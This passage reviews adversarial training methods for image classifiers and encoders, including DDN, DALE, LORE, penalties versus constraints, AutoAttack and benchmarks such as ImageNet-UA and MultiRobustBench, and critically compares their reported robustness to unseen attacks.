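*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes DDN, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools the model, without using a penalty. After each gradient step, DDN places the altered image at a chosen distance from the original, then cuts that distance by 5% if the image already fools the model and raises it by 5% if it doesn't. Rony and colleagues capped the distance at 1 when training on CIFAR-10. Their model reached 67.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the model of Mądry and colleagues,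 which had trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

None of the three came close to the ℓ2 penalty on unseen attacks. MMA scored 2.6 points below the fixed ℓ2 budget. DDN had the lowest unseen mean of all 14 models, although its clean accuracy was also the lowest. IAAT beat the fixed ℓ∞ budget by 1.6 points, but only because it scored very high on random noise. Without noise and blur, it averaged 33.4%, compared with 39.0% for the fixed budget. IAAT and DDN were also extremely weak against StAdv, the attack on which the penalised model had its largest lead over fixed-budget ℓ2 training.

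This shows that not every method of fitting perturbations to individual pictures gives broad robustness, but the particular distribution of sizes that the penalty produces could still do so. MMA and DDN stop at the decision boundary, and IAAT's budgets stay near the largest change the model can withstand. The penalised attack, as published, continues past the boundary as long as the loss rises faster than the penalty, so it may change a correctly classified picture more than any of the other three methods.

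### Training on the smallest successful perturbations

The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack is a penalised attack that makes the smallest successful change, with a separate penalty weight for each picture. Rony and colleagues found that the best weights for MNIST pictures ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. A single weight for all pictures, as in the ℓ2 penalty method, can't produce the smallest successful change on each of them, because the change will be larger than necessary on some and too small to succeed on others.

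In their three-class CIFAR-10 experiment, Azizmalayeri and Rohban compared a model trained on C&W perturbations with models trained by three other methods, using ℓ2 PGD attacks with budgets from 0.1 to 2. As the budget grew, the C&W-trained model lost accuracy faster than the others. Azizmalayeri and Rohban attribute this to its small training perturbations.

If they are right, the result supports the importance of perturbation size as much as it supports their method. Both attacks use a penalty, so a Lagrangian objective isn't enough by itself, even against ordinary ℓ2 attacks. The test included no warps or recolourings, so it can't show whether minimal perturbations also do worse on unseen attack families, though DDN's results suggest they do.

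### The missing comparison

A decisive experiment would keep the same loss, starting noise, gradient scaling and number of steps, and change only how the attack controls the size of the perturbation. The first model would train with the penalty. The second would train without it and give every image the same ℓ2 budget, updated throughout training to match the current average perturbation size under the penalty. The third would give each image a hard budget equal to the size the penalised attack reached on that image.

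If the second model matched the penalised model, neither the penalty nor the uneven perturbation sizes would matter. If only the third model matched it, the benefit would come from how the penalty distributes perturbation sizes. If the penalised model beat both, the penalty would be improving the search for perturbations in some other way. All three models would need to have similar clean accuracy and be tested against warps and recolouring.

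Published work answers this question only in part. Sinha and colleagues matched the budget to the size of WRM's perturbations, but they tested only on MNIST and only with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found the penalty slightly worse on CIFAR-10, but they didn't match the perturbation sizes, and their tests on unfamiliar images used random corruptions rather than tuned attacks.

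More recent methods vary the perturbation size without a penalty. Bai and colleagues set a shared budget for each small batch of pictures, based on how steep the loss is on that batch compared with a running estimate for the whole dataset. If the target budget is 8 and the batch is 1.5 times as steep as usual, its budget is 12. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* sets a budget for each picture and reports consistent improvements to PGD training, TRADES and MART. Either method could serve as a comparison for the ℓ2 penalty, but no later study seems to have compared penalised and hard-budget training at equal perturbation size on unseen attack families.

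## Does a learned multiplier beat a tuned fixed weight?

The multiplier on clean loss has had a more direct test than the price on perturbation size, because Robey and colleagues ran their algorithm, DALE, both with and without the step that updates ν. Without that step, ν is an ordinary fixed weight on clean loss. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, tested with 20-step PGD:

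| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| Learned ν, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Learned ν, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Learned ν, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed ν = 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed ν = 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

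With ρ at 0.8 or 1.0, the learned version beat TRADES on both measures. Robey and colleagues tried ten fixed weights, and none came within 2 points of the best robust accuracy, 51.7%. They conclude that DALE's robustness depends on updating ν.

The results support this only at the robust end of the range. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 both had higher clean and robust accuracy than the learned version at ρ = 0.5. In a separate sweep, the learned version with ρ = 0.4 matched the clean accuracy of the fixed weight of 0.1, but its robust accuracy was 5 points lower.

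The fixed weight of 0.1 gave the highest robust accuracy of the ten they tried, but it was also the smallest, so the best fixed weight may well lie between 0 and 0.1. It couldn't be zero, because the worst-case loss in these runs measures how much the output changes, and a model that gives every picture the same output would score perfectly on it. The experiment therefore compares a tuned ρ with a fixed weight that they may not have finished tuning.

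Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The paper reports ρ = 0.8 twice, with clean accuracies of 85.0% and 83.8%. The appendix labels the 51.7% run ρ = 1.1, and the sweep gives 82.2% and 51.2% for ρ = 1.0.

### The lead over TRADES

Learning the multiplier doesn't explain DALE's higher clean accuracy. The TRADES run used a weight of 6 on robustness, which is equivalent to a weight of about 0.17 (1/6) on clean loss. This is between DALE's fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2, so all three runs had nearly the same objective. They also reached nearly the same robust accuracy, but the TRADES model's clean accuracy was about 6 points lower.

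Some other difference in training must be responsible. One candidate is the scale of the objective, since dividing it by 6 makes each parameter update smaller and gives weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, more relative influence. The tuning was also uneven, because Robey and colleagues searched over ρ, the dual step size and the noise level for DALE but took the weights for TRADES and MART from earlier papers.

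Other researchers have reported better results for TRADES with the same weight and architecture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports 82.4% clean accuracy and 52.7% under 20-step PGD, slightly above DALE's best pair. The paper's own method, ARoW, also uses a fixed weight and reached 85.3% and 53.8%. DALE had the same clean accuracy at ρ = 0.7, but its robust accuracy was 50.3%. The 2022 figures come from a different training set-up, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They show that a fixed weight can reach 51.7%, and that changing the set-up can matter more than learning the multiplier.

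DALE was tested only on attacks from the family it was trained on, so even if the learned multiplier clearly beat a tuned fixed weight, that would not be evidence of robustness to warps or recolouring.

### Why more weight on clean loss lowered clean accuracy

Raising DALE's fixed weight on clean loss from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy from 86.8% to 84.5%, although a higher weight would be expected to raise it. When Zhang and colleagues made an equivalent change to the TRADES weight, also on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by about 5 points. DALE's clean accuracy must eventually rise as the weight increases, because a very large weight on clean loss amounts to ordinary training, which reached 94.0%.

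Robey and colleagues don't discuss this. A mix-up over which loss the weight multiplied would explain the drop in clean accuracy, but it should also have raised robust accuracy, which fell by 3.5 points.

The choice of checkpoint is a more likely cause. According to Robey's thesis, the reported results come from the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Robust accuracy often peaks soon after the first learning-rate cut and then declines, while clean accuracy may still be improving. If a larger clean weight makes robust accuracy peak earlier, the selected model has had less time to improve on clean images.

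Overfitting could also contribute. A larger ν increases the total loss, which makes parameter updates larger and weight decay relatively weaker. The model may then fit the unaltered training images more closely without doing better on new ones. Neither explanation has direct support, since the paper shows no training curves for the fixed-weight runs.

### Does ρ carry over to a new model?

The best evidence for the constraint in these experiments is that the same ρ gave similar clean accuracy in networks of different sizes. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 at eleven values of ρ from 0.1 to 1.1, and at each value the two networks' clean accuracies were within 1.7 percentage points of each other. A developer who knew the right ρ for the small network could have reused it for the large one.

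Robust accuracy was less predictable. The ResNet-18 was most robust at ρ = 1.1, while the ResNet-50 peaked at ρ = 0.6, with 86.1% clean and 52.0% robust accuracy. At ρ = 0.5, the ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 6 points lower than the ResNet-18's. Clean accuracy also depended on the strength of the training attack. With ρ held at 1.0, it was 87.2% with one attack step and 81.0% with twenty.

The best fixed weight seems to vary between networks as well. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tuned TRADES on a smaller ResNet-10 and chose a weight of 9, whereas Robey and colleagues had used 6. So a developer who wants the most robust model has to search again for each new network with either method. The constraint saves work mainly for someone who needs a particular level of clean accuracy.

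### LORE: a multiplier for each picture

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, apply the idea to visual encoders such as CLIP's image network. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other models then use. Their starting point is FARE, an earlier method that fine-tunes a pretrained encoder φ₀ into a more robust encoder φ:

min over φ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

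FARE keeps the embedding of an attacked picture close to the one that the original encoder gave the unaltered picture, and needs no labels. But with large budgets, clean accuracy drops sharply early in training. LORE therefore limits how far the embedding of each unaltered picture may move:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖²

If the original embedding has length 10 and ρ = 0.1, the new one must stay within about 3.2 of it. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that under this limit, the embedding's cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 2√ρ. CLIP uses this similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, to match pictures with text. For ρ = 0.1 the bound is 0.63, which is too loose to guarantee that a picture keeps its best caption.

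Each picture has its own constraint, so it needs its own multiplier. A small network takes φ₀(x) as input and returns this multiplier, a nonnegative number λ(x). For each batch, a PGD attack first finds the perturbations. Five updates to the encoder then reduce the attacked distance plus λ(x) times the excess movement on unaltered pictures. Finally, one update to the multiplier network raises λ(x) for pictures whose embeddings have moved too far and lowers it for the rest.

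The table compares LORE with FARE on ImageNet-100 for CLIP and on the full ImageNet for DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures alone. The robust accuracies are for APGD, a stronger relative of PGD, at the training budget:

| Encoder | ℓ∞ budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4 | 58.1% | 71.5% | 19.0% | 34.7% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 4 | 70.6% | 73.5% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
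| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 4 | 69.2% | 77.3% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 8 | 55.1% | 75.1% | 8.1% | 13.7% |

These gains show the value of protecting the clean embeddings, but not of learning the multiplier, because FARE has no separate term for clean images. To test the multiplier, Khodabandeh and colleagues added the squared movement of the clean embedding to FARE's objective with a fixed weight. They varied this weight, trained ten LORE models with different values of ρ, and plotted clean against robust accuracy on ImageNet-100. At similar clean accuracy, LORE was more robust. This is better evidence for a learned multiplier than DALE's, because the advantage wasn't confined to one end of the range.

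But LORE's weight also differs between pictures, while the fixed weight was the same for all of them. When Khodabandeh and colleagues replaced the multiplier network with a single learned number, clean accuracy stayed about the same but robust accuracy fell substantially. They did not compare this simpler version with the fixed weights. The gain may therefore come from varying the weight between pictures, which a developer could also do with preset weights.

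The number of updates may matter too. LORE updates the encoder five times per batch, and going from one update to three or five improved both kinds of accuracy. The FARE models trained for the same number of passes through the data, so if they used the usual single update per batch, they had far fewer updates. The extra updates probably don't explain the whole difference, because LORE often reached a given robust accuracy in less training time than FARE.

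None of the tests used a tuned attack from an unseen family. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried the Square attack, which searches without gradients, but it stays within an ℓ∞ budget. LORE's lead over FARE fell from 7.5 points on unaltered pictures to 3.5 under this attack at a budget of 4. LORE also generally did better than FARE under Gaussian noise and common corruptions. On 13 further datasets, which introduced new kinds of picture but no new kinds of attack, LORE had higher average accuracy than FARE both with and without an attack.

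### Constraints or penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should use a constraint whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because finding the right penalty weight can take several training runs. In one example, setting at least half of a network's parameters to zero took seven runs with a penalty, while a constrained method can do it in one.

In another example, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 did. The constrained model had 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalised model closest to the target. The grid was coarse, and they acknowledge that a weight between 1 and 2.15 might have worked. Learning the multiplier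 added about 5% to training time in this task and under 2% in the other.

Their other practical argument is that a stated limit improves accountability. Raising it is a visible change that other people can question, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning even when it weakens a safety or fairness requirement.

They also describe the advantages of penalties: a penalty works with standard training code, often gives an acceptable result with moderate tuning, and suits goals that have no natural threshold, where a hard limit would be arbitrary. Clean accuracy in adversarial training often has no natural threshold. A researcher who wants to see the whole trade-off has to train several models anyway, as Robey and colleagues did with eleven values of ρ. A constraint is more useful to a company whose product must stay above a set accuracy, although ρ limits the loss, not the error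 rate.

A constraint can also select solutions that no fixed weight would, as in the problem of minimising cos x. The same can happen with clean loss. Take models A and B from the earlier two-model example, where the clean loss may be at most 0.6, and add a third, C:

| Model | Worst-case loss | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.4 | 0.5 |

C is the best model that meets the limit, but a fixed weight on clean loss favours A below 2.5 and B above it. At exactly 2.5, A and B both have a weighted sum of 3.5 and C has 3.65, so no fixed weight selects C.

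A plain dual update doesn't reach C either, because training alternates between A and B as the multiplier oscillates around 2.5. An augmented Lagrangian can converge to C.

DALE uses the plain update, and its guarantee relies on a rich model class. With such a class, some fixed weight does almost as well as the constraint. The theory therefore gives reason to expect a learned multiplier to find a good weight in one run, but not to expect it to produce a better model than the best fixed weight.

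Real training doesn't solve these problems exactly, so the multiplier's path may matter as well as its final value. In LORE, a high λ(x) early in fine-tuning helped prevent the initial collapse in clean accuracy. A preset schedule that starts high and falls might have the same effect.

If the dual step size is too small, the multiplier may not reach a useful value before training ends, and if it is too large, training may oscillate. Estimating the constraint from small batches also adds noise to the dual updates. Robey and colleagues set the dual step size to a tenth of the learning rate and extended training from the more usual 120 passes through the data to 200, so that ν could settle before the first cut in the learning rate. Damping reduces oscillation but adds another setting to tune, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained methods are not yet as easy to use as ordinary optimisers.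 A model that meets the limit on the training data may not meet it on new data, so a developer still has to check clean accuracy on held-out images, whether training used a constraint or a penalty.

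## How far the gains hold across wider and stronger tests

Azizmalayeri and Rohban's 5.9-point lead on CIFAR-10 is in mean accuracy over seven alterations, each tested at one strength. A different measure, a stronger attack or a different set of alterations could change which model performs best.

### Mean accuracy and union accuracy

Suppose two models face a warp and a recolouring on the same ten pictures:

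| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures still correct under the warp | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Pictures still correct under the recolouring | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Mean accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest accuracy under any one attack | 50% | 50% |
| Union accuracy | 50% | 0% |

An attacker who can try both attacks on each picture fools model B every time but never fools model A on the first five pictures. Mean accuracy suits a developer who expects a mixture of attacks that don't adapt to the model, while union accuracy suits one who expects a persistent attacker. Both measures depend on which attacks are in the set. Adding easy attacks raises the mean, and adding one attack that defeats every model reduces every model's union accuracy to zero.

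Azizmalayeri and Rohban report a "union mean" of 49.1% for their penalised model on CIFAR-10. This is the model's average accuracy across ten alterations, not its union accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly under all ten. The model scores 1.5% on one of the ten, LPA, so its union accuracy can't exceed 1.5%.

Published accuracies on single attacks don't determine union accuracy, but the lowest of them is always a ceiling. The table gives these ceilings for CIFAR-10, for all ten alterations and for the four kinds of attack in Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set (ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and recolouring):

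| Measure | Fixed ℓ2 budget | PAT | ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all ten | 43.2% | 44.1% | 49.1% |
| Ceiling on union over all ten | 1.2% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Mean over the four | 42.6% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Ceiling on union over the four | 19.7% | 43.2% | 41.6% |

The penalised model scores higher on both means, while PAT has the higher ceiling on both sets. The true union accuracies could be well below these ceilings. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT-self, its ceiling was 30.2% and its union accuracy was 21.9%.

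### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). PGD is especially likely to miss successful perturbations when the gradient gives little information about where they are, a problem called gradient masking.

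Suppose a classifier's raw score for the right class is 5 higher than any other. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it raises the lead to 500. The probability of the right class then differs from 1 by about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and running it for 40 steps instead of 10 doesn't help. The model looks far more robust, although exactly the same perturbations fool it.

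AutoAttack combines four attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-T aims at particular wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of differences between raw scores, so multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't affect it.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a particular wrong class.
- Square makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

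A picture counts as correct only if the model withstands all four, so AutoAttack itself measures union accuracy.

Kang and colleagues found a striking case of PGD going wrong. They compared a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 with a classifier built on DINOv2, which had no adversarial training. These are their accuracies on ImageNet-100, where "APGD" means the first two AutoAttack components together:

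| ℓ∞ test budget | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, APGD | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5% | 64.1% | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 44.6% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 15.7% | 13.6% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 8, PGD makes DINOv2 look more than twice as robust as the adversarially trained network, although DINOv2 has no robustness. Quadrupling the budget should make an attack much more successful, but it lowered DINOv2's accuracy under PGD by less than 5 points, which is a warning sign about the PGD results.

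Azizmalayeri and Rohban ran AutoAttack only on PAT and their own model. They report only 40-step PGD results for the other twelve CIFAR-10 models in their comparison, including the one with a fixed ℓ2 budget, so the penalty's lead over fixed-budget ℓ2 training is uncertain on the pixel attacks. The lead was about 3 points under PGD, but the penalised model scored 9 to 10 points lower under AutoAttack. If the fixed-budget model lost only 5 points, it would be ahead under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This is plausible, since the ResNet-50 above lost at most 2 points on ImageNet-100 and 3 to 6 on the full ImageNet.

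AutoAttack also puts the penalised model ahead of PAT in the four-attack ceilings, reversing their earlier order. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks falls to 38.5% for the penalised model and 33.8% for PAT, and these become their new ceilings. So the available results don't show which model has the higher union accuracy.

Some of the other methods have had stronger tests. Khodabandeh and colleagues tested LORE with APGD and Square, and Dai and colleagues tested 16 published models, including PAT, with APGD-T and FAB-T. The comparison between DALE's learned and fixed weights used 20-step PGD.

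AutoAttack has no standard equivalent for warps, recolourings and simulated weather, and gradient-free search isn't an easy substitute. When Kang and colleagues replaced the gradient search in their attacks with 1,000 random tries per picture, accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% under the gradient search. Gradient masking could therefore inflate results on the attacks where the penalty and PAT have their largest leads over fixed-budget training.

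### Kang and colleagues' original suite

The original suite has six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Kang and colleagues run each at six strengths, because results at a single strength can be misleading. One of their ℓ2-trained models appeared to withstand small elastic warps well but failed on larger ones.

To put the attacks on a common scale, each model's accuracy is compared with a reference, which is the best accuracy that models trained on that attack achieve at each strength. A model's score on an attack is its total accuracy over the six strengths divided by the total of the reference accuracies, times 100. For example, totals of 240 and 400 give a score of 60. The overall score is the mean over the six attacks.

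Each attack takes 200 steps and targets a randomly chosen wrong class. Targeting a random class makes the attack easier to withstand than one that can succeed with any wrong class, especially on ImageNet-100, where the nearest wrong class may be a similar breed of dog.

Fixed-budget ℓ2 training scored 50.7, which was hard to beat. Methods without adversarial training did far worse, although they kept more of their clean accuracy. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of simple random alterations, scored 23.2. A large network trained on about a billion images scored 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same network trained without those images. None of the models used a Lagrangian method.

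### ImageNet-UA

In a 2023 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues expanded the suite to 19 attacks and called eighteen of them new. Four of the eighteen (JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor) were already in the original suite. The score uses eight core attacks, which are JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor and four additions:

- Wood overlays a pattern of rings.
- Glitch greys the picture and shifts its colours within horizontal bars.
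- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel averages the colours within blocks.

Each attack uses PGD to tune the effect's settings, such as the intensity of each snowflake, and the score is the mean accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength. People could identify 91.2% of the attacked pictures, compared with 95.4% of the originals. They did worst on Glitch, identifying 80.2%.

PAT is the only method with a Lagrangian attack in the published comparisons, alone and with the variation term. These are the results for ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100:

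| Training | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2 |
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget | 79.7% | 17.5 |
| Fixed ℓ2 budget | 71.6% | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation term | 69.4% | 29.5 |

PAT's lead over fixed-budget ℓ2 training is only 1.2 points here, though its clean accuracy is 3.4 points higher. The paper's main text gives the best fixed-budget score as 22.6, which would make the lead 3.6 points. Either lead is much smaller than PAT's lead on the warps and recolourings in its own tests. Most of the eight attacks are plainly visible, so PAT isn't meant to cover them.

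On the full ImageNet, DINOv2 had the highest score (27.7), ahead of a vision transformer trained with a small ℓ∞ budget (25.8). Given DINOv2's results under APGD, its first place may not reflect real robustness. Kang and colleagues suggest that future work use AutoAttack instead of plain PGD as a comparison.

The score is also a mean, so it can hide complete failures against individual attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, scored 19.2, compared with 13.9 for a ResNet-50 trained with a fixed ℓ2 budget. But its accuracy under the JPEG attack was 0.0%, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks is also zero.

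The unseen mean for the ℓ2 penalty combines tuned attacks with random corruptions, and the benchmark gives another reason to keep them separate. When the attacks were not tuned, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix scored 59.1% and the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 scored 43.2%. When the attacks were tuned, the AugMix model scored 3.5% and the ℓ2-trained model scored 13.9%. The training method that does better against random changes can therefore do worse against an attacker, and a single average over both depends on how much weight each is given.

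### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues run each of MultiRobustBench's nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, which makes 181 tests when unaltered pictures are included. The attacks are ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, recolouring, StAdv, elastic, two forms of JPEG, and a combination of the two LPIPS attacks, PPGD and LPA.

The benchmark scores a model on each test by dividing its accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack, and gives the result as a percentage. If the model gets 30% and the ResNet-18 gets 60%, the score is 50. This keeps an attack that is hard for every model from dominating the result. The average score is the mean over all the tests, and the worst-case score is the lowest. The worst-case score differs from union accuracy because it is based on an attacker who uses the same attack on every picture. Models A and B would have the same worst-case score.

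The best average score was 67.8, for a model trained on three ℓp attacks with extra data. TRADES under ℓ2 with a million synthetic images was second, at 65.4. The best worst-case scores were 3.3 for PAT with the variation term, 3.0 for PAT alone and 2.5 for manifold regularisation. These three models ranked fourth to sixth on the average score. Manifold regularisation penalises changes in the network's activations under random perturbations and uses no adversarial examples.

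A worst-case score of 3.3 means that even the best model had less than 4% of the reference accuracy on at least one test, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. The tests are severe, though. The strongest warps have twice the StAdv bound that Azizmalayeri and Rohban used, and the strongest ℓ∞ attacks have about three times the usual budget of 8. PAT also had a small advantage, because the benchmark's LPIPS attacks resemble its training attack. By the benchmark's count, PAT's training covered 11.6% of the tests, compared with 2.8% for the ℓ2-trained TRADES model.

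Warps were the hardest attacks overall. An ℓ∞-trained model with synthetic data had the best average score on elastic warps, 38.5. PAT had the best on StAdv, 50.4, so its protection against one kind of warp doesn't carry over fully to another.

Another measure, the *stability constant*, is close to what the envelope argument for the ℓ2 penalty concerns. It compares a model's accuracy under a training attack with its accuracy under other attacks of about the same difficulty, where difficulty is the error of the reference ResNet-18. The constant is the largest difference in accuracy divided by the difference in difficulty, so lower is better. It was 5,823 for PAT and 1,110 for PGD training under ℓ2.

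This doesn't show that a penalty makes a model less stable, because a tiny difference in difficulty can produce a huge constant. Dai and colleagues advise comparing only models trained on the same attack. Comparing a model trained with an ℓ2 penalty to one trained with a fixed ℓ2 budget would be fairer, but the benchmark doesn't include the penalised model.

### Training on several attacks at once

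A developer who wants broad robustness can also train on several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two versions in 2019, and both run every attack on each image. AVG training lowers the average of the losses, and MAX training lowers the highest. If three attacks produce losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, the AVG loss is 1.5 and the MAX loss is 3.

Multiple steepest descent (MSD), from Maini and colleagues, merges the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks into one. At every step it tries an update under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. One perturbation can therefore combine steps taken under different norms, which three separate attacks would not produce.

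These methods are designed for the attacks in the set, and their benefits don't extend far beyond it. In Azizmalayeri and Rohban's CIFAR-10 tests, MSD had a clean accuracy of 80.6% and averaged 46.9% on unseen attacks, slightly below plain ℓ2 training and well below the penalised model. On StAdv it scored 14.9%, 5 points lower than ℓ2 training.

MSD had the highest accuracy of all 14 models on PGD₀, at 70.2%. But PGD₀ resembles the ℓ1 attacks that MSD trains on, because both tend to concentrate on a few pixels. Without PGD₀, MSD's mean accuracy is 43.0%, compared with 45.1% for ℓ2 training.

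The original suite of Kang and colleagues gave similar results. Joint training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding a warp to the training attacks isn't a reliable remedy either. Models trained jointly on ℓ∞ and elastic attacks never withstood elastic attacks as well as models trained on a moderate elastic attack alone. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that elastic warps made PAT's worst-case score fall during training, and adding those warps to the training attacks barely changed the pattern.

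Training with one well-chosen attack can work about as well as combining several. On ImageNet-100, a model that Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained with a fixed-budget JPEG attack had an unseen mean of 36.6%, less than a point below PAT's and 3.9 points below the penalised model's. But much of that mean came from noise and blur, and without them the model averaged 32.7%, compared with 37.0% for PAT and 38.6% for the penalised model.

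The most successful multi-attack method in the benchmarks is the meta-noise generator (MNG) of Madaan, Shin and Hwang, which had the best average score on MultiRobustBench. It randomly picks one ℓp attack for each image. A second network learns to generate noise, and the classifier must give similar outputs for the original, attacked and noisy versions of each image. This requirement resembles the variation term.

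*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains up to three copies of a network, one each on unaltered pictures, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks. At regular intervals it averages the copies' parameters and restarts each copy from the average. The mixing ratio used in the averaging acts like a fixed penalty weight, but on the parameters instead of the losses. Wang and colleagues report that the resulting network transfers well to unseen perturbations.

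### Refusing to classify

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced in 2020, produces a model that can reject inputs from unfamiliar attacks instead of classifying them. For slightly perturbed images, the training target stays close to the correct label. As the perturbation grows, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. This is meant to keep the model unsure about perturbations that are larger than those in training or of another kind. The system then rejects any input on which the model's confidence is below a threshold.

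Ordinary robust accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier that can reject inputs, because it counts rejections as errors. Suppose the classifier receives 100 warped pictures, classifies 30 correctly, rejects 60 and misclassifies 10. Its accuracy is 30%, but only 10% of the attacks caused an undetected mistake. A model that can't reject inputs might classify 50 correctly and 50 wrongly. Which is better depends on how much harm a rejection does. A content filter could pass rejected pictures to a human reviewer, but a self-driving car can't stop every time its classifier rejects one.

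A fair test must also use an attack that searches for wrong answers with high confidence, because an attacker gains nothing from a mistake that the system rejects. None of the three benchmarks includes this method, and their scores give no credit for rejecting an input.

### More data and larger models

Extra training data can raise average robustness by as much as a specialised method. Kang and colleagues also built a CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, and the table compares networks of the same design on it:

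| Training | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8 | 86.1% | 41.5 |
| Fixed ℓ2 budget of 1 | 82.3% | 45.8 |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ budget of 8, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4 |
| MNG | 88.9% | 51.1 |
| Fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 50 million pictures | 95.2% | 51.2 |
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget of 4, 50 million pictures | 92.4% | 51.5 |

A generative model produced the 50 million pictures, which make the dataset about 1,000 times larger. With this larger dataset, fixed-budget training matched MNG and kept much higher clean accuracy. PixMix, which blends training pictures with patterned images such as fractals, added 6 points to TRADES at this budget.

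MNG scored 51.1, which is 5.3 points above the better ℓ2-trained model in the table. The paper's main text makes this advantage look larger by comparing MNG with an ℓ2-trained model that scored 21.4. Some of the 5.3-point lead may come from extra data, because MNG's clean accuracy of 88.9% matches the MultiRobustBench entry that used extra images, while the entry without them had 81.5%.

Extra training data doesn't help equally against every attack. When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to PAT, the average score rose to 69.1, higher than any model on their leaderboard, although these experiments used weaker ℓp attacks than the leaderboard did. The worst-case score hardly changed, and the lowest scores on StAdv and recolouring fell substantially. PAT and the ℓ2 penalty improve most over ℓ2 training on those two attacks, so more data may not provide the same gains as these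 methods.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Dai and colleagues found that, among ResNets trained with PAT, ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, the two smaller designs generally had better average scores than the two larger ones. They suggest that larger networks overfit more to the training attack. When trained with PAT, however, the larger ResNets tended to do better in the worst case on StAdv and recolouring. Kang and colleagues found that the score of ConvNeXt-V2 networks without adversarial training rose from 9.8 with 29 million parameters to 19.1 with 198 million.

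### Current standing

No method seems to be the agreed leader on unseen attacks in 2025–26. In the broad rankings, which date from 2023, MNG and fixed-budget training with large amounts of data do best on average, and PAT with the variation term does best in the worst case. Newer methods are hard to place in these rankings because ALR was tested on a different set of attacks and LORE has no results for tuned attacks from unseen families.

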